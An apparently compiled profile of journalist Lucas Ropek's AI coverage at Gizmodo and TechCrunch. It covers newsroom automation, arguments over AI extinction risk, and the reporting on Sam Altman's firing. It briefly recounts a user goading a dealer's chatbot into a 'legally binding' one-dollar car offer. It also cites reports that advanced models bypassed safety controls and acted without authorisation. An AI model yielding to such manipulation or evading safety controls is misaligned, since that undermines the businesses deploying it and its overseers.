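# Lucas Ropek's Gizmodo reporting on AI companies, risk claims and the AI industry

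## Who Lucas Ropek is and how he reported on AI at Gizmodo

Lucas Ropek is an American technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence for Gizmodo, a technology news and opinion site, during the boom that followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. He joined Gizmodo in 2021, mainly to write about computer security. He now writes for TechCrunch, a site that follows start-ups and the technology industry.

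In his Gizmodo work on AI, Ropek repeatedly argued that talk of AI ending the world is exaggerated, that nobody should take OpenAI or its chief executive, Sam Altman, at their word, and that AI safety should first address police surveillance. He made these arguments in short news posts, lists and columns, which were often jokey, so how seriously to take a claim depends a good deal on the kind of article it appears in.

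### From ransomware to chatbots

Before Gizmodo, Ropek worked for a daily newspaper in Massachusetts and a trade publication in California, according to his old Gizmodo staff biography, *Lucas Ropek*. He graduated from Kenyon College in Ohio. The biography lists his beat as "cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, cryptocurrency, dumb things Elon Musk has said" and related topics.

Lucas Ropek covered security at Gizmodo before he covered AI. In the summer of 2021 he wrote about ransomware, the new director of the federal cybersecurity agency, and ANOM, the phone that the FBI had used to trap criminals around the world. By the autumn of 2022 he was also writing about AI. Along with his stories on a Russian-speaking hacking group and a Greek journalist who believed he was a target of spyware, Gizmodo ran his piece on OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, which included a request for a cyberpunk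 picture of John F. Kennedy as King of Westeros. He was still covering security in the spring of 2023, when he reported that a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange had employed no dedicated security staff.

Ropek never stopped covering surveillance. In the same weeks of 2023 when he was writing about chatbots, Gizmodo also published his articles on an investment firm's talks about selling NSO spyware to American police, and on a visit by Swedish police to a privacy company whose user data they wanted. This background probably helps explain how he viewed the AI industry. Security reporters usually write about companies that failed to protect people or state agencies that watched them. A reporter who has spent two years on such stories will tend to ask who will misuse a new technology, and will have less patience with the question of whether it might one day act on its own.

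It is unclear exactly when Ropek moved to TechCrunch. Gizmodo's archive of his work includes an article on criticism of the US health secretary's response to an attack on a health agency, almost certainly the August 2025 shooting at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. His byline was appearing at TechCrunch by July 2026, and Gizmodo now describes him as "previously a staff writer."

### Gizmodo's style and the forms he used

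Gizmodo began in 2002 and calls itself "one of the internet's very first tech news blogs." It promises "fiercely independent reporting and commentary," and its articles tend to combine the two. The house style is irreverent. Writers swear, tease their subjects and give their verdict in the subheading. One of Ropek's articles on the leak of secret Pentagon documents has a subheading that ends "Uh, what?", and the full subheading of another, from 2025, is "This seems good." G/O Media, which the private equity firm Great Hill Partners set up in 2019, owned the site for most of Ropek's time there and sold it in 2024 to Keleops, a European publisher.

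Gizmodo's staff list shows one senior editor and two staff reporters for technology news, one of whom is Ropek. One page of his Gizmodo archive, covering roughly the month from early December 2023, holds twenty articles. Nine are about AI, and about a third concern Musk or his companies. Ropek could not have investigated every story from scratch at that pace, and he did not claim to.

Much of this output was aggregation, meaning news articles built mainly on other outlets' reporting, with Ropek's own summary and comment. One example is his December 2023 report on Altman as a boss, whose subheading opens with the words "New reports." Reporters at other outlets spoke to the sources, so Ropek's version repeats any errors they made and doesn't independently confirm what they got right. He chose the story and added his judgement of it, so his aggregated articles are good evidence of what he thought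 worth telling but, taken alone, weak evidence of what happened inside a company.

He also made illustrated lists. In 2022 he seems to have compiled one of films about surveillance, judging by a Gizmodo subheading about Hollywood classics to "make you feel like you're being watched." In April 2023 he collected warnings about AI from people worried about it, under a subheading about whether we should "uh, maybe heed those warnings." Such a list cannot settle whether the warnings were right, and Ropek's own view was not fixed. By December he was writing that fears of world-ending AI had run ahead of the technology.

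The third form was a weekly AI column he wrote in late 2023. Each instalment combined an opinionated lead item, a "Question of the day" and highlights of the week's news. He did his own interviews for the column and stated his opinions openly, so it is the best source for his views, such as his complaint that the European Union's AI law left a loophole for police technology. Unlike an aggregated post, an interview is first-hand evidence, but of what the interviewee believes, and Ropek chose whom to interview.

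### His warning to journalists

In the last week of April 2023, days after BuzzFeed shut its newsroom, Ropek published a Gizmodo essay, *After the Death of BuzzFeed News*, urging journalists to treat AI as an "existential threat" to their livelihoods. He thought reporters had been too busy marvelling at the technology to notice a "corporate shift towards media automation."

Ropek started from an email in which BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told the staff he was about to lay off that the company would "bring AI enhancements to every aspect of our sales process." Ropek took this to mean that BuzzFeed now thought automated content was cheaper than reporters. That reading is a stretch, since Peretti was talking about sales. Ropek's other examples are stronger. Insider had announced that it would try out AI, and then that it would cut 10 percent of its staff. The technology site CNET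 had secretly used an AI program to write explainers, many of them full of errors, and then also cut 10 percent of its staff. CNET denied any connection, but its editor-in-chief became its "senior vice president of AI content strategy."

Ropek also cited executives' remarks on earnings calls with investors. The chief financial officer of the newspaper chain Gannett had said that AI could "create efficiencies" that would help save at least $220 million a year, and the head of The Arena Group, which owned *Sports Illustrated*, had credited it with "productivity improvements." Ropek conceded that the executives seemed to avoid the word "layoffs." To connect their remarks to job cuts, he relied on a media analyst, Daniel Kurnos, who had told the trade publication Digiday that investors' questions came down to "how automation can replace people." Although the essay was personal, much of its evidence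 came from other people's reporting.

Ropek argued that journalists were more exposed to automation than other workers because of who owns newsrooms. News has no dependable source of revenue, he wrote, so newsrooms have ended up with private equity firms that want quick profits. He cited a 2022 New York University study of local newspapers under such owners, which found that coverage had shifted from local to national news, which is easier to syndicate. It also found that voters came to know less about local policy and took less part in politics. Ropek reasoned that owners who had already accepted worse journalism in return for lower costs would do so again with AI, and that the remaining reporters would spend their days editing an algorithm's output.

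This is the best part of the essay, because it holds even if AI writes badly, as long as owners will accept bad copy. It also resolves an apparent contradiction in his work that year. In April he told readers that generative AI "is coming for your job," and by December a subheading on one of his articles described workplace chatbots as close to "worthless." Both can be true if employers care more about cost than quality.

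Other steps in his argument have weaker support. He pointed to a Gannett advertisement for journalists who would spend part of their time "obtaining, cleaning and automating data" as a sign of things to come, and guessed that the data would come from something like ChatGPT. The wording could equally describe the automated sports scores and weather reports that newspapers were publishing years earlier. He also quoted a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could "impact" as much as a quarter of the labour force in the United States and Europe, and a McKinsey forecast of some 400 million workers displaced worldwide. AI can affect a job without eliminating it, and Ropek acknowledged that such predictions are "hotly disputed."

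He then turned from newsrooms to the wider economy and to universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone that technology executives often propose as a remedy for lost jobs. He called it a "PR dodge" meant to keep the public calm while AI companies made their products indispensable. He argued that Congress had no will to pass it, and that a society where most people had no work might be miserable even with the payments. His claim about Congress is a little too confident, since Congress had sent money to most American households three times in 2020 and 2021, though as emergency relief rather than a permanent income. His own remedies were union organising, which was already growing in the media, and regulation of the kind that Italy and other European countries were starting to apply. He added that he might be guilty of "pessimistic alarmism," and that AI could turn out to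 be a passing fad.

The Philippine news site Rappler (2023) discussed the essay within days, in an article for World Press Freedom Day, and made the causal claim more cautiously than Ropek had. It suggested that perhaps there really was an economic downturn and the existence of AI tools had merely emboldened managers to cut.

Ropek named half a dozen publishers in the essay, but not his own employer, G/O Media, which was owned by a private equity firm. G/O could soon have joined the list. That summer Gizmodo published an AI-written article about *Star Wars*, and in August its sister site Jalopnik, which covers cars, let a "Jalopnik Bot" write two pieces, as Gizmodo Australia (2023) recounted with some embarrassment. The technology blog Techdirt was harsher. Its article *G/O Media Execs Full Speed Ahead On Injecting Half-Cooked ‘AI’* accused management of wanting a cheap machine for producing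 clickbait and quoted a complaint that G/O "values quantity over quality."

By the end of the year, Fast Company Middle East had listed the media companies that had become "irrationally exuberant over AI." The list included G/O Media as well as CNET, Gannett and The Arena Group, all three of which Ropek had singled out in April. Arena had published an AI-written article in *Men's Journal* with serious factual errors, and product reviews in *Sports Illustrated* under the names of authors who did not exist, though the supplier denied that AI had written the reviews. Ropek was right within months about the quality of what publishers would be willing to print, but his evidence that AI had caused that spring's layoffs was mostly their timing.

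### At TechCrunch

His TechCrunch work reads differently, at least in its headlines and summaries, which editors often write or rewrite. The aggregator page Feedbagel's *Lucas Ropek* collects those from July 2026, and most are brisk product news. One summary described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released that month, as promising "improvements across a range of areas, including cybersecurity." Another, on his article about Meta's coding model Muse Spark 1.1, presented it as given that businesses want this sort of automation and are buying more of it. By contrast, his December 2023 coverage of Google's rival to ChatGPT had a question under the headline about whether the product lived up to the hype.

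Some of the change must come from his employer, since TechCrunch writes for people in the industry and has less reason to make fun of them. But the products also improved, and a reporter who called chatbots nearly worthless in 2023 would have had trouble saying the same of the coding tools of 2026 at any publication. He still aggregated other outlets' reporting, as in another July headline about Microsoft "reportedly" training its salespeople to talk down OpenAI and Anthropic.

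Ropek is still suspicious when a company talks about danger. In mid-July Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a commercial about asking "hard questions" of AI. Landymore (2026) put the implied threat in his headline, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. Ropek's article, "Anthropic's newest ad is creeping people out," focused on the company's motive. Its summary called the commercial a "marketing stunt" that used criticism of AI to make Anthropic look responsible, and said that the company had long tried to present itself as the ethical alternative to its competitors.

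## His argument that AI's threat to humanity is exaggerated

Anthropic's commercial repeated a kind of warning that Ropek had been covering since 2023. That spring, two public documents made the possibility of AI wiping out humanity ordinary news. In April he asked whether people who feared this might have a point, and by December he had decided that they did not.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

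The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released the pause letter in late March 2023. The signatories asked AI companies to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should force them to stop if they refused. They wanted the companies to use the pause to agree on safety rules, with outside experts checking that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt."

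Gizmodo's *500 Top Technologists and Elon Musk Demand Immediate Pause of Advanced AI* named Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, among the signatories. The number rose quickly, and by the morning of 29 March, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported more than twice as many as Gizmodo had.

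The letter's signatories worried about the near-term risks of propaganda and lost jobs, and also asked whether anyone should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us."

The extinction statement of 30 May covered only the worst case. Published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, it reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the total at more than 350. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's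 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

### From an open question to a verdict

Gizmodo's report on the pause letter does not appear in Ropek's archive for those weeks, so a colleague probably wrote it. Ropek was covering the chatbots themselves, and the subheading of one of his March articles, listed in Gizmodo's archive, described Google's new chatbot as "just as unhinged as its peers."

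He wrote about the warnings in April, in Gizmodo's *7 Times Smart People Said AI Would Spin Out of Control* (the full title adds "and Destroy Us All"). In a short introduction, he contrasted companies hoping to make money from AI with academics and industry experts who urged caution, some of whom predicted catastrophe if nobody regulated the technology. He asked whether the fear was "just further hype" or whether the critics "maybe have a point," and told readers to judge from the quotations. He took no side on the danger itself, though the word "further" suggests that he already thought the products were oversold.

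In late December 2023, Ropek opened Gizmodo's *AI's World-Ending Capabilities Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* by writing that people in Silicon Valley liked to claim AI could end the world, and that the week's news had provided "more than a few examples of why that isn't true." The subheading criticized "AI doomerism," a mostly dismissive name for the view that AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity.

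His argument takes up one paragraph. He wrote that AI products "don't even perform their limited function properly half the time" and that those that do work are often not "doing anything particularly revolutionary." He concluded that AI was not going to threaten humanity "anytime soon."

The rest of the article is a digest of the week's AI stories, several of them by colleagues, and it supports his argument less than the introduction leads readers to expect. Only two of the nine items clearly show AI doing a job badly: a car dealer's chatbot that offered to sell a customer a vehicle for a dollar, and some ugly AI-assisted restorations of old films. The publisher of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* had banned AI-generated art from its finished products, but that policy is about artists and isn't evidence of how well the software draws. Ropek's own item on suspected child sexual abuse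 images in a well-known training dataset describes a serious harm of a different kind from incompetence.

Other items count against his argument. His colleague Maxwell Zeff wrote that a new version of the image generator Midjourney had "truly wowed users," and an unsigned item called a music generator's output "impressive." Earlier that month, Ropek himself had covered a new model from the French start-up Mistral. Its users said it easily beat one of OpenAI's best models, according to the subheading in Gizmodo's archive.

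The weekly digest's introduction argues that AI could not end the world and that it would not threaten humanity soon, though this theme may have been little more than a way to introduce the links. The first claim is much stronger, and a bad week for chatbots could hardly establish it, though it might support the second.

### The reporting behind his view

The story of the dollar car came from *I'd Buy That for a Dollar*, a longer Gizmodo column Ropek had published days earlier, in which he called workplace chatbots close to worthless. A Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had installed a chatbot from Fullpath, a company that told dealers they could add ChatGPT to their websites with "zero effort." Chris Bakke, a technology executive, got it to offer him a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for a dollar and to add that the offer was legally binding, with "no takesie backsies." Bakke had goaded it into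 using that exact wording. Fullpath answered that its software helped tens of thousands of serious shoppers every day, that anyone with time to spare could make any chatbot look silly, and that it had just released an update to ban pranksters.

Ropek then tried the chatbot of another dealer, Quirk Chevrolet in Massachusetts. It discussed Harry Potter, espionage and the film *Three Days of the Condor* with him, and wrote a poem about Chevrolet that he thought sounded like bad advertising copy. The site then blocked him.

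These episodes are better evidence that the technology was hard to control than that it was weak, though Ropek treated them as signs of a poor product, which for a car dealer they were. The program could discuss spy films, write verse and, other users claimed, produce computer code for a maths problem, which is much more than its job required. The dealer's problem was that it would do these things for anyone who asked. The pause letter's signatories had made a similar complaint on a larger scale, about systems that even their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control." Ropek's best anecdote therefore partly supports the people he was arguing against.

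Two shorter items further down the column support his first premise better, because they show models failing at plain clerical work without anyone trying to trick them. Researchers at the start-up Patronus tested leading models, including a version of GPT-4, by giving them filings from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and asking basic questions about them. More often than not, the models refused to answer or invented figures. Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews called a massage table a desk and described a brand of tennis balls as smelly when only seven of 4,300 reviews mentioned an odour. Ropek took the first story from CNBC and the second from Bloomberg.

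Ropek had also tried to deflate the technology's image in May 2023, with an article on the American contractors who labelled data for OpenAI at $15 an hour. Their work helped train ChatGPT to respond better to users' requests. The article summarised reporting by NBC News, in which one contractor, Alexej Savreux, said of the work that "there would be no AI language systems without it." The UCLA Faculty Association's *And then there is this* (2023) quoted the article and commented that there were "people behind the curtain." Their role is a good reason to ask who does the work and what they earn, but it is a poor guide to how capable the trained system may become, since a system can surpass the people who helped train it.

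In April 2024, Ropek reported in Gizmodo that global corporate investment in AI had fallen by about 20 percent in 2023, to $189.2 billion, even though hype about AI peaked that year. He drew on an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Investment was highest in 2021, at $337 billion. Most of the 2023 drop came from mergers and acquisitions, which fell by 31.2 percent.

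Ropek included contrary figures, reporting that investment had grown thirteenfold in a decade and that investors had funded 897 new AI companies in the United States in 2023, against 122 in China. His larger omission was the kind of AI receiving the money. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) also recorded that spending on generative AI, the type behind ChatGPT and Midjourney, soared while the total shrank. Investors were moving money from other parts of the field into the most talked-about one. So the headline number was correct, but it did not show that investors had stopped believing the hype.

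That same spring, a subheading in his Gizmodo archive called AI music "little more than a very expensive joke." He doubted that the machines were good enough to take over, but he did think AI could do harm. Early in 2024 he was also writing about online disinformation, threatened jobs and the Pentagon's use of automation to choose targets for airstrikes.

### Why weak products did not answer the warnings

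The people behind the two documents were mostly talking about AI systems more advanced than the products of 2023. Russell told Gizmodo that existing models already threatened democracy through disinformation, but that the next generation could bring graver dangers. People could lose control of the world and their own future, he said, as gorillas had lost theirs to humans. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, likewise warned that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence." He compared the situation to the years before COVID-19, when few people were thinking about pandemics, and said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place."

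If the danger lies in later systems, a chatbot that gives away cars is evidence about how far off those systems are, but it is little evidence about whether they would be dangerous once built.

*Why Worry?*, by the editors of the magazine Asterisk, made the opposing case well in June 2023, partly because it conceded so much. It agreed that current language models "don't live up to the hype," which is more or less Ropek's premise, and declined to endorse "any particular story of certain doom." The editors were scared anyway, because AI systems had become more capable for a decade as developers used more computing power to train them, and they saw "no reason to believe that human intelligence represents a natural limit." If the trend continued, they wrote, people would build machines that matched or exceeded human intelligence "within our lifetimes."

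The editors listed ways they might be wrong: the trend could break, machines might surpass people at every mental task and still have no goals of their own, or politicians and executives might decide sensibly how much to delegate to them. The case for worry is weakest on the question of goals, since a graph of rising capability cannot show what goals a capable system would have. Russell answered that nobody knew whether language models had already formed internal goals. That uncertainty is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't make the danger likely. Some researchers also thought he overstated how mysterious the models are.

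Ropek's denial that the threat would come "anytime soon" is literally compatible with Asterisk's expectation that the technology would arrive within a lifetime. They disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Hendrycks saw that time as an opportunity to prepare, whereas Ropek wrote as though it were a reason to stop talking about the subject. He needed a further argument for that, perhaps that nobody can usefully prepare for machines that don't exist yet, or that the effort would take attention away from present harms.

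Other sceptics did make the second of these arguments. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, told Gizmodo in March 2023 that chatbots were "mimicking" the form of human language without its depth, and worried that exaggerating their abilities would distract from more pressing problems. After the extinction statement, the critics in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* pointed to exploited labour, stolen data and AI's energy use. These objections are stronger than Ropek's because they would still apply if the products improved.

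### The claim that fear is marketing

Many sceptics in 2023 went further and argued that AI companies were spreading fear to sell their products. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media panics over technology, made this argument that April in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. "The paranoia is the marketing," she wrote of Altman's habit of calling his technology scary. She quoted Brian Merchant of the *Los Angeles Times*, who argued that scaring off customers is no concern "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises." She also borrowed the argument that alarm about disinformation had made Facebook's advertising look irresistible, and that alarm about superintelligence might do the same for OpenAI with investors and recruits.

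Ropek did not make this claim in his April list or his December article. In April he raised the possibility of hype without saying who would profit from it, and in December he attributed the talk of doom to Silicon Valley without giving a motive. He came closest in his 2026 TechCrunch article on Anthropic's commercial, but that article was about a single advertisement.

In 2023 he seemed more suspicious of the donors behind the warnings. In his dollar-car column, he repeated a Politico report that the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US military, had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND had recently received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and is particularly interested in AI risks. Ropek introduced RAND's part in the order with the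 words "Worse still." But funding policy research is different from using fear to sell a chatbot.

Readers could find another motive in Gizmodo's *Congress gives Sam Altman a big kiss*. Regulation can protect an established company by making it too expensive for competitors to enter the market. A company could seek such rules even if nobody feared its products, so evidence for this motive doesn't establish the marketing claim either.

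The marketing claim is somewhat persuasive for chief executives, but it doesn't explain the list of signatories well. The signatories included professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology and had no chatbot to sell. Meta had AI products to promote, but its leaders did not sign, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, compared "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion. Weiss-Blatt quoted a remark that Altman had made by 2016, years before ChatGPT, about discussing an attack by AI as a way the world might end. She used it to make him look ridiculous, but it also suggests that he believed in the danger. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* acknowledged that Musk, who gained publicity from his warnings, "might actually believe it, too."

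Events in September 2026 made it harder to claim that warnings about AI are insincere, at least those from Anthropic. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added in the post, which was quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). According to Coxon, many executives used milder words in public than in private, the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were marketing. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend (alignment science), agreed with him. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance at above 10 percent within the next decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

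Sincere people can still be wrong, and employees of one company may have persuaded each other. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, made the more practical complaint that Coxon had not told anyone what to do about the threat.

### How the premises have held up

Of Ropek's two premises, the claim that working AI is rarely revolutionary has held up worse since 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR found that this length was about an hour, mostly on software tasks, and had been doubling roughly every seven months.

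Success half the time is close to the standard that Ropek accused AI products of missing in 2023, when he complained about how they handled customer service and simple questions about company filings. A model that finishes half of the software tasks that take a programmer an hour is also unreliable, but it is not worthless. METR's tasks have answers that can be checked, unlike much office work, so the figure doesn't mean that AI could do half of all one-hour jobs. The trend does undercut Ropek's "anytime soon," since he thought the danger was remote because the technology "just isn't all that advanced."

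Ropek's complaint about reliability has held up better. In September 2026, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, made a more serious version of it. He argued that AI misbehaves "frequently" and "severely" because developers cannot program it to behave in a particular way, The Washington Times reported.

Ropek also tacitly assumed that unreliable AI is harmless. Marks gave a reason to doubt this when he noted that major AI companies had admitted for the first time that advanced models had bypassed safety controls and carried out unauthorised external activity.

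That admission does not come close to showing that AI threatens humanity. But it concerns a failure of control, as the Watsonville episode did, and the car dealer's chatbot there could do nothing worse than make a silly offer.

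## His reporting on OpenAI and Sam Altman

Ropek also distrusted the people selling AI, including Altman. He wrote about Altman's character in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board fired him.

### Altman's removal and return

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Altman ran its for-profit arm, which raised money and sold products and was partly owned by Microsoft. The nonprofit's board had the final say over Altman, who had signed the extinction statement that May. The board had a duty to manage the research in society's interest and no duty to make money for anyone.

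OpenAI's directors fired Altman on 17 November. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications," according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had quit when Altman was fired. OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned, and it had more than 700 signatures within three days, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Altman was chief executive again days after his removal. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had forced him out to stay on the board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and the new board agreed to investigate what had happened.

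The old board had explained little, so theories multiplied. Reuters pointed to a research advance called Q*, which seemed to let a model do basic maths without help, but other sources soon played it down. Other outlets described a conflict between Altman, who was raising money to speed up the research, and Helen Toner, a board member from Georgetown University who wanted to go more slowly.

### The "terrible boss" article

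Ropek weighed the theories in his Gizmodo article *New Report Accuses Sam Altman of Being a Terrible Boss*, which takes nearly all its facts from two newspapers.

The harshest claims came from the Washington Post, which relied on "two people with knowledge of the situation." They said the board had received complaints that Altman was "psychologically abusive" and set employees against each other, and that these complaints were "a major factor" in his removal. Some directors were already debating what to do about him, and believed he had lied to them to try to get rid of Toner. The two sources may have been well informed, but readers could not tell whether they were directors defending their own decision.

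Ropek took the details of Altman's quarrel with Toner from the Wall Street Journal. She had co-written a paper on AI safety that was, in his words, "moderately critical" of OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT when it did. Altman allegedly accused her of harming the company, then met other directors and urged them to fire her. Toner told the Journal on the record that the board's aim was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission," but she would not discuss the immediate cause of Altman's firing.

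Ropek himself thought Altman's reported conduct was "not exactly anomalous CEO behavior" but might "explain a few things," and that Altman was courting the press to control the story of his return. He also wrote that Altman had tried to get "a co-worker fired," which understates the allegation. Toner was a director, one of the few people with the power to dismiss Altman, and a chief executive who schemes against a director is weakening the check on himself.

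Ropek considered two explanations for the firing. One was that Altman and the board had fought over how fast to turn the technology into products, which he thought had some support. The other was Altman's personality, which "more and more evidence" suggested was "a big problem too." Ropek also quoted a third explanation from the Post's sources, that directors felt Altman's behaviour would make it impossible for them to oversee him, but he did not discuss it. This is a claim about governance, and it would matter even if Altman's personality were not a problem and everyone agreed about the pace.

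The headline sounds more certain than the article. It and the subheading both attribute the charges to the newspapers, but a reader who saw only the phrases "terrible boss" and "a manipulative liar who liked to go behind people's backs" would think the matter more or less settled. Ropek began the article by admitting that nobody outside really knew why the board had acted, and ended it by repeating that there was "a lot we just don't know."

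He was also careful about the staff revolt, the best evidence that Altman was not a terrible boss. He wrote that employees had seemed very loyal, but that the Post had noted the firing endangered a deal that would have let long-serving staff sell their shares. Some signatories may have wanted Altman back and some the money, but many probably wanted both. He did not include a reply from OpenAI or mention asking for one.

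In *‘He’s a Megalomaniac’*, published by Gizmodo in March 2024, Ropek explained why this mattered. The article summarised complaints about Altman that investors had made to Insider, almost all anonymously. The main exception was Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of Databricks, whom Ropek identified as a rival. Ropek repeated Insider's caution about "sour grapes" and conceded that there was "nothing particularly special" about the allegations. The world has millions of jerks, he wrote, but few of them run a powerful company set on reshaping everyone else's life. The argument is sound, though it makes the loss of oversight more important than the bad manners in his December headline.

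### Later evidence on the firing

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the board fired Altman because the two sides no longer trusted each other, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

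This counted against the first of Ropek's two explanations. But OpenAI had commissioned the review and decided how much of it to release. At the same time, it put Altman back on the board, giving him what the blog post *OpenAI: The Board Expands* called "one very solid vote for Sam Altman," and added three new directors.

Toner gave her side that May. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quoted her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release "on Twitter" and denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened them. She also said that after her paper came out, Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Toner had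 lost this fight and had reason to justify herself, as Hetzner noted, but her claim about ChatGPT was specific enough that the other directors could contradict it if it was false.

The same month, it emerged that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company, which may explain why so much of the early reporting had relied on unnamed people. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back and that he had not known about the clause, but added, "This is on me."

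Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, released *The OpenAI Files* in June 2025. Much of the material had already appeared in the press, as Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, but it shows that the doubts went beyond the board. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told staff in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The journalist Karen Hao had reported that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who left in 2020 and went on to run a competitor, described Altman's tactics as "psychological abuse," almost the phrase the Post's sources used. OpenAI again did not comment to Fortune.

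The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, described a file of about seventy pages that the board had compiled after secret memos from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who fired Altman. The file accused Altman of a "consistent pattern" of lying, including about safety procedures. Altman gave Farrow and Marantz numerous interviews, according to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026).

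Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* summarised two examples. In the first, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4, but this turned out to be a misrepresentation when a director asked for the paperwork. In the second, from Sutskever's memos, Altman cited the company's general counsel to Murati while playing down the need for safety approvals. The lawyer told her he was "confused where sam got that impression."

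These examples make it hard to treat safety and trust as separate issues, the way OpenAI's summary of the review did. A board that has no objection to the safety of any existing product still cannot judge the next one if it cannot believe what the chief executive says about the tests.

In May 2026, several of the people involved testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that described a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of pitting executives against one another. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says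 Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, "creating chaos." The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who fired Altman, said the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty.

Altman said he disagreed with all four. He blamed the conflict on "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He has also accused the directors of deceiving him by promising during the negotiations that he was coming back and then naming someone else as chief executive. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI #10* that Altman left out that he had set the board public deadlines during those negotiations and demanded that all the directors resign.

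The court never decided who was right. Bennett and Holmes reported in *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case.

The testimony closely matches what the Post's two sources had said, sometimes down to the wording. If those sources were among the witnesses, some of the agreement may be the same people repeating themselves, and Murati and Sutskever have since founded their own AI companies. Still, four named people said it under oath, at legal risk. Sutskever did so even though he had signed the letter asking for Altman's return, which he said he did to save the company from destruction. The claims Ropek repeated, that Altman lied and set people against each other, now have good support. The claim of psychological abuse has less. Ropek was right to link Altman's personality to the firing, but his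 explanation was too narrow, since the directors' main complaint was that they could not do their job.

### Later articles on OpenAI

In February 2024, Ropek examined OpenAI's claim that the New York Times had paid someone to "hack" ChatGPT. OpenAI made the claim in a court filing responding to the Times' lawsuit, which accused it of training its models on the paper's articles without permission. In Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accuses the New York Times of ‘Hacking’ ChatGPT*, Ropek quoted the filing at length and suggested, labelling it a guess, that the paper had hired a contractor to see whether the chatbot would reproduce its stories. He asked both sides for comment. The early version that Quartz republished has no reply from either, but he later added a long statement from the Times' lawyer, who said the paper was "simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence."

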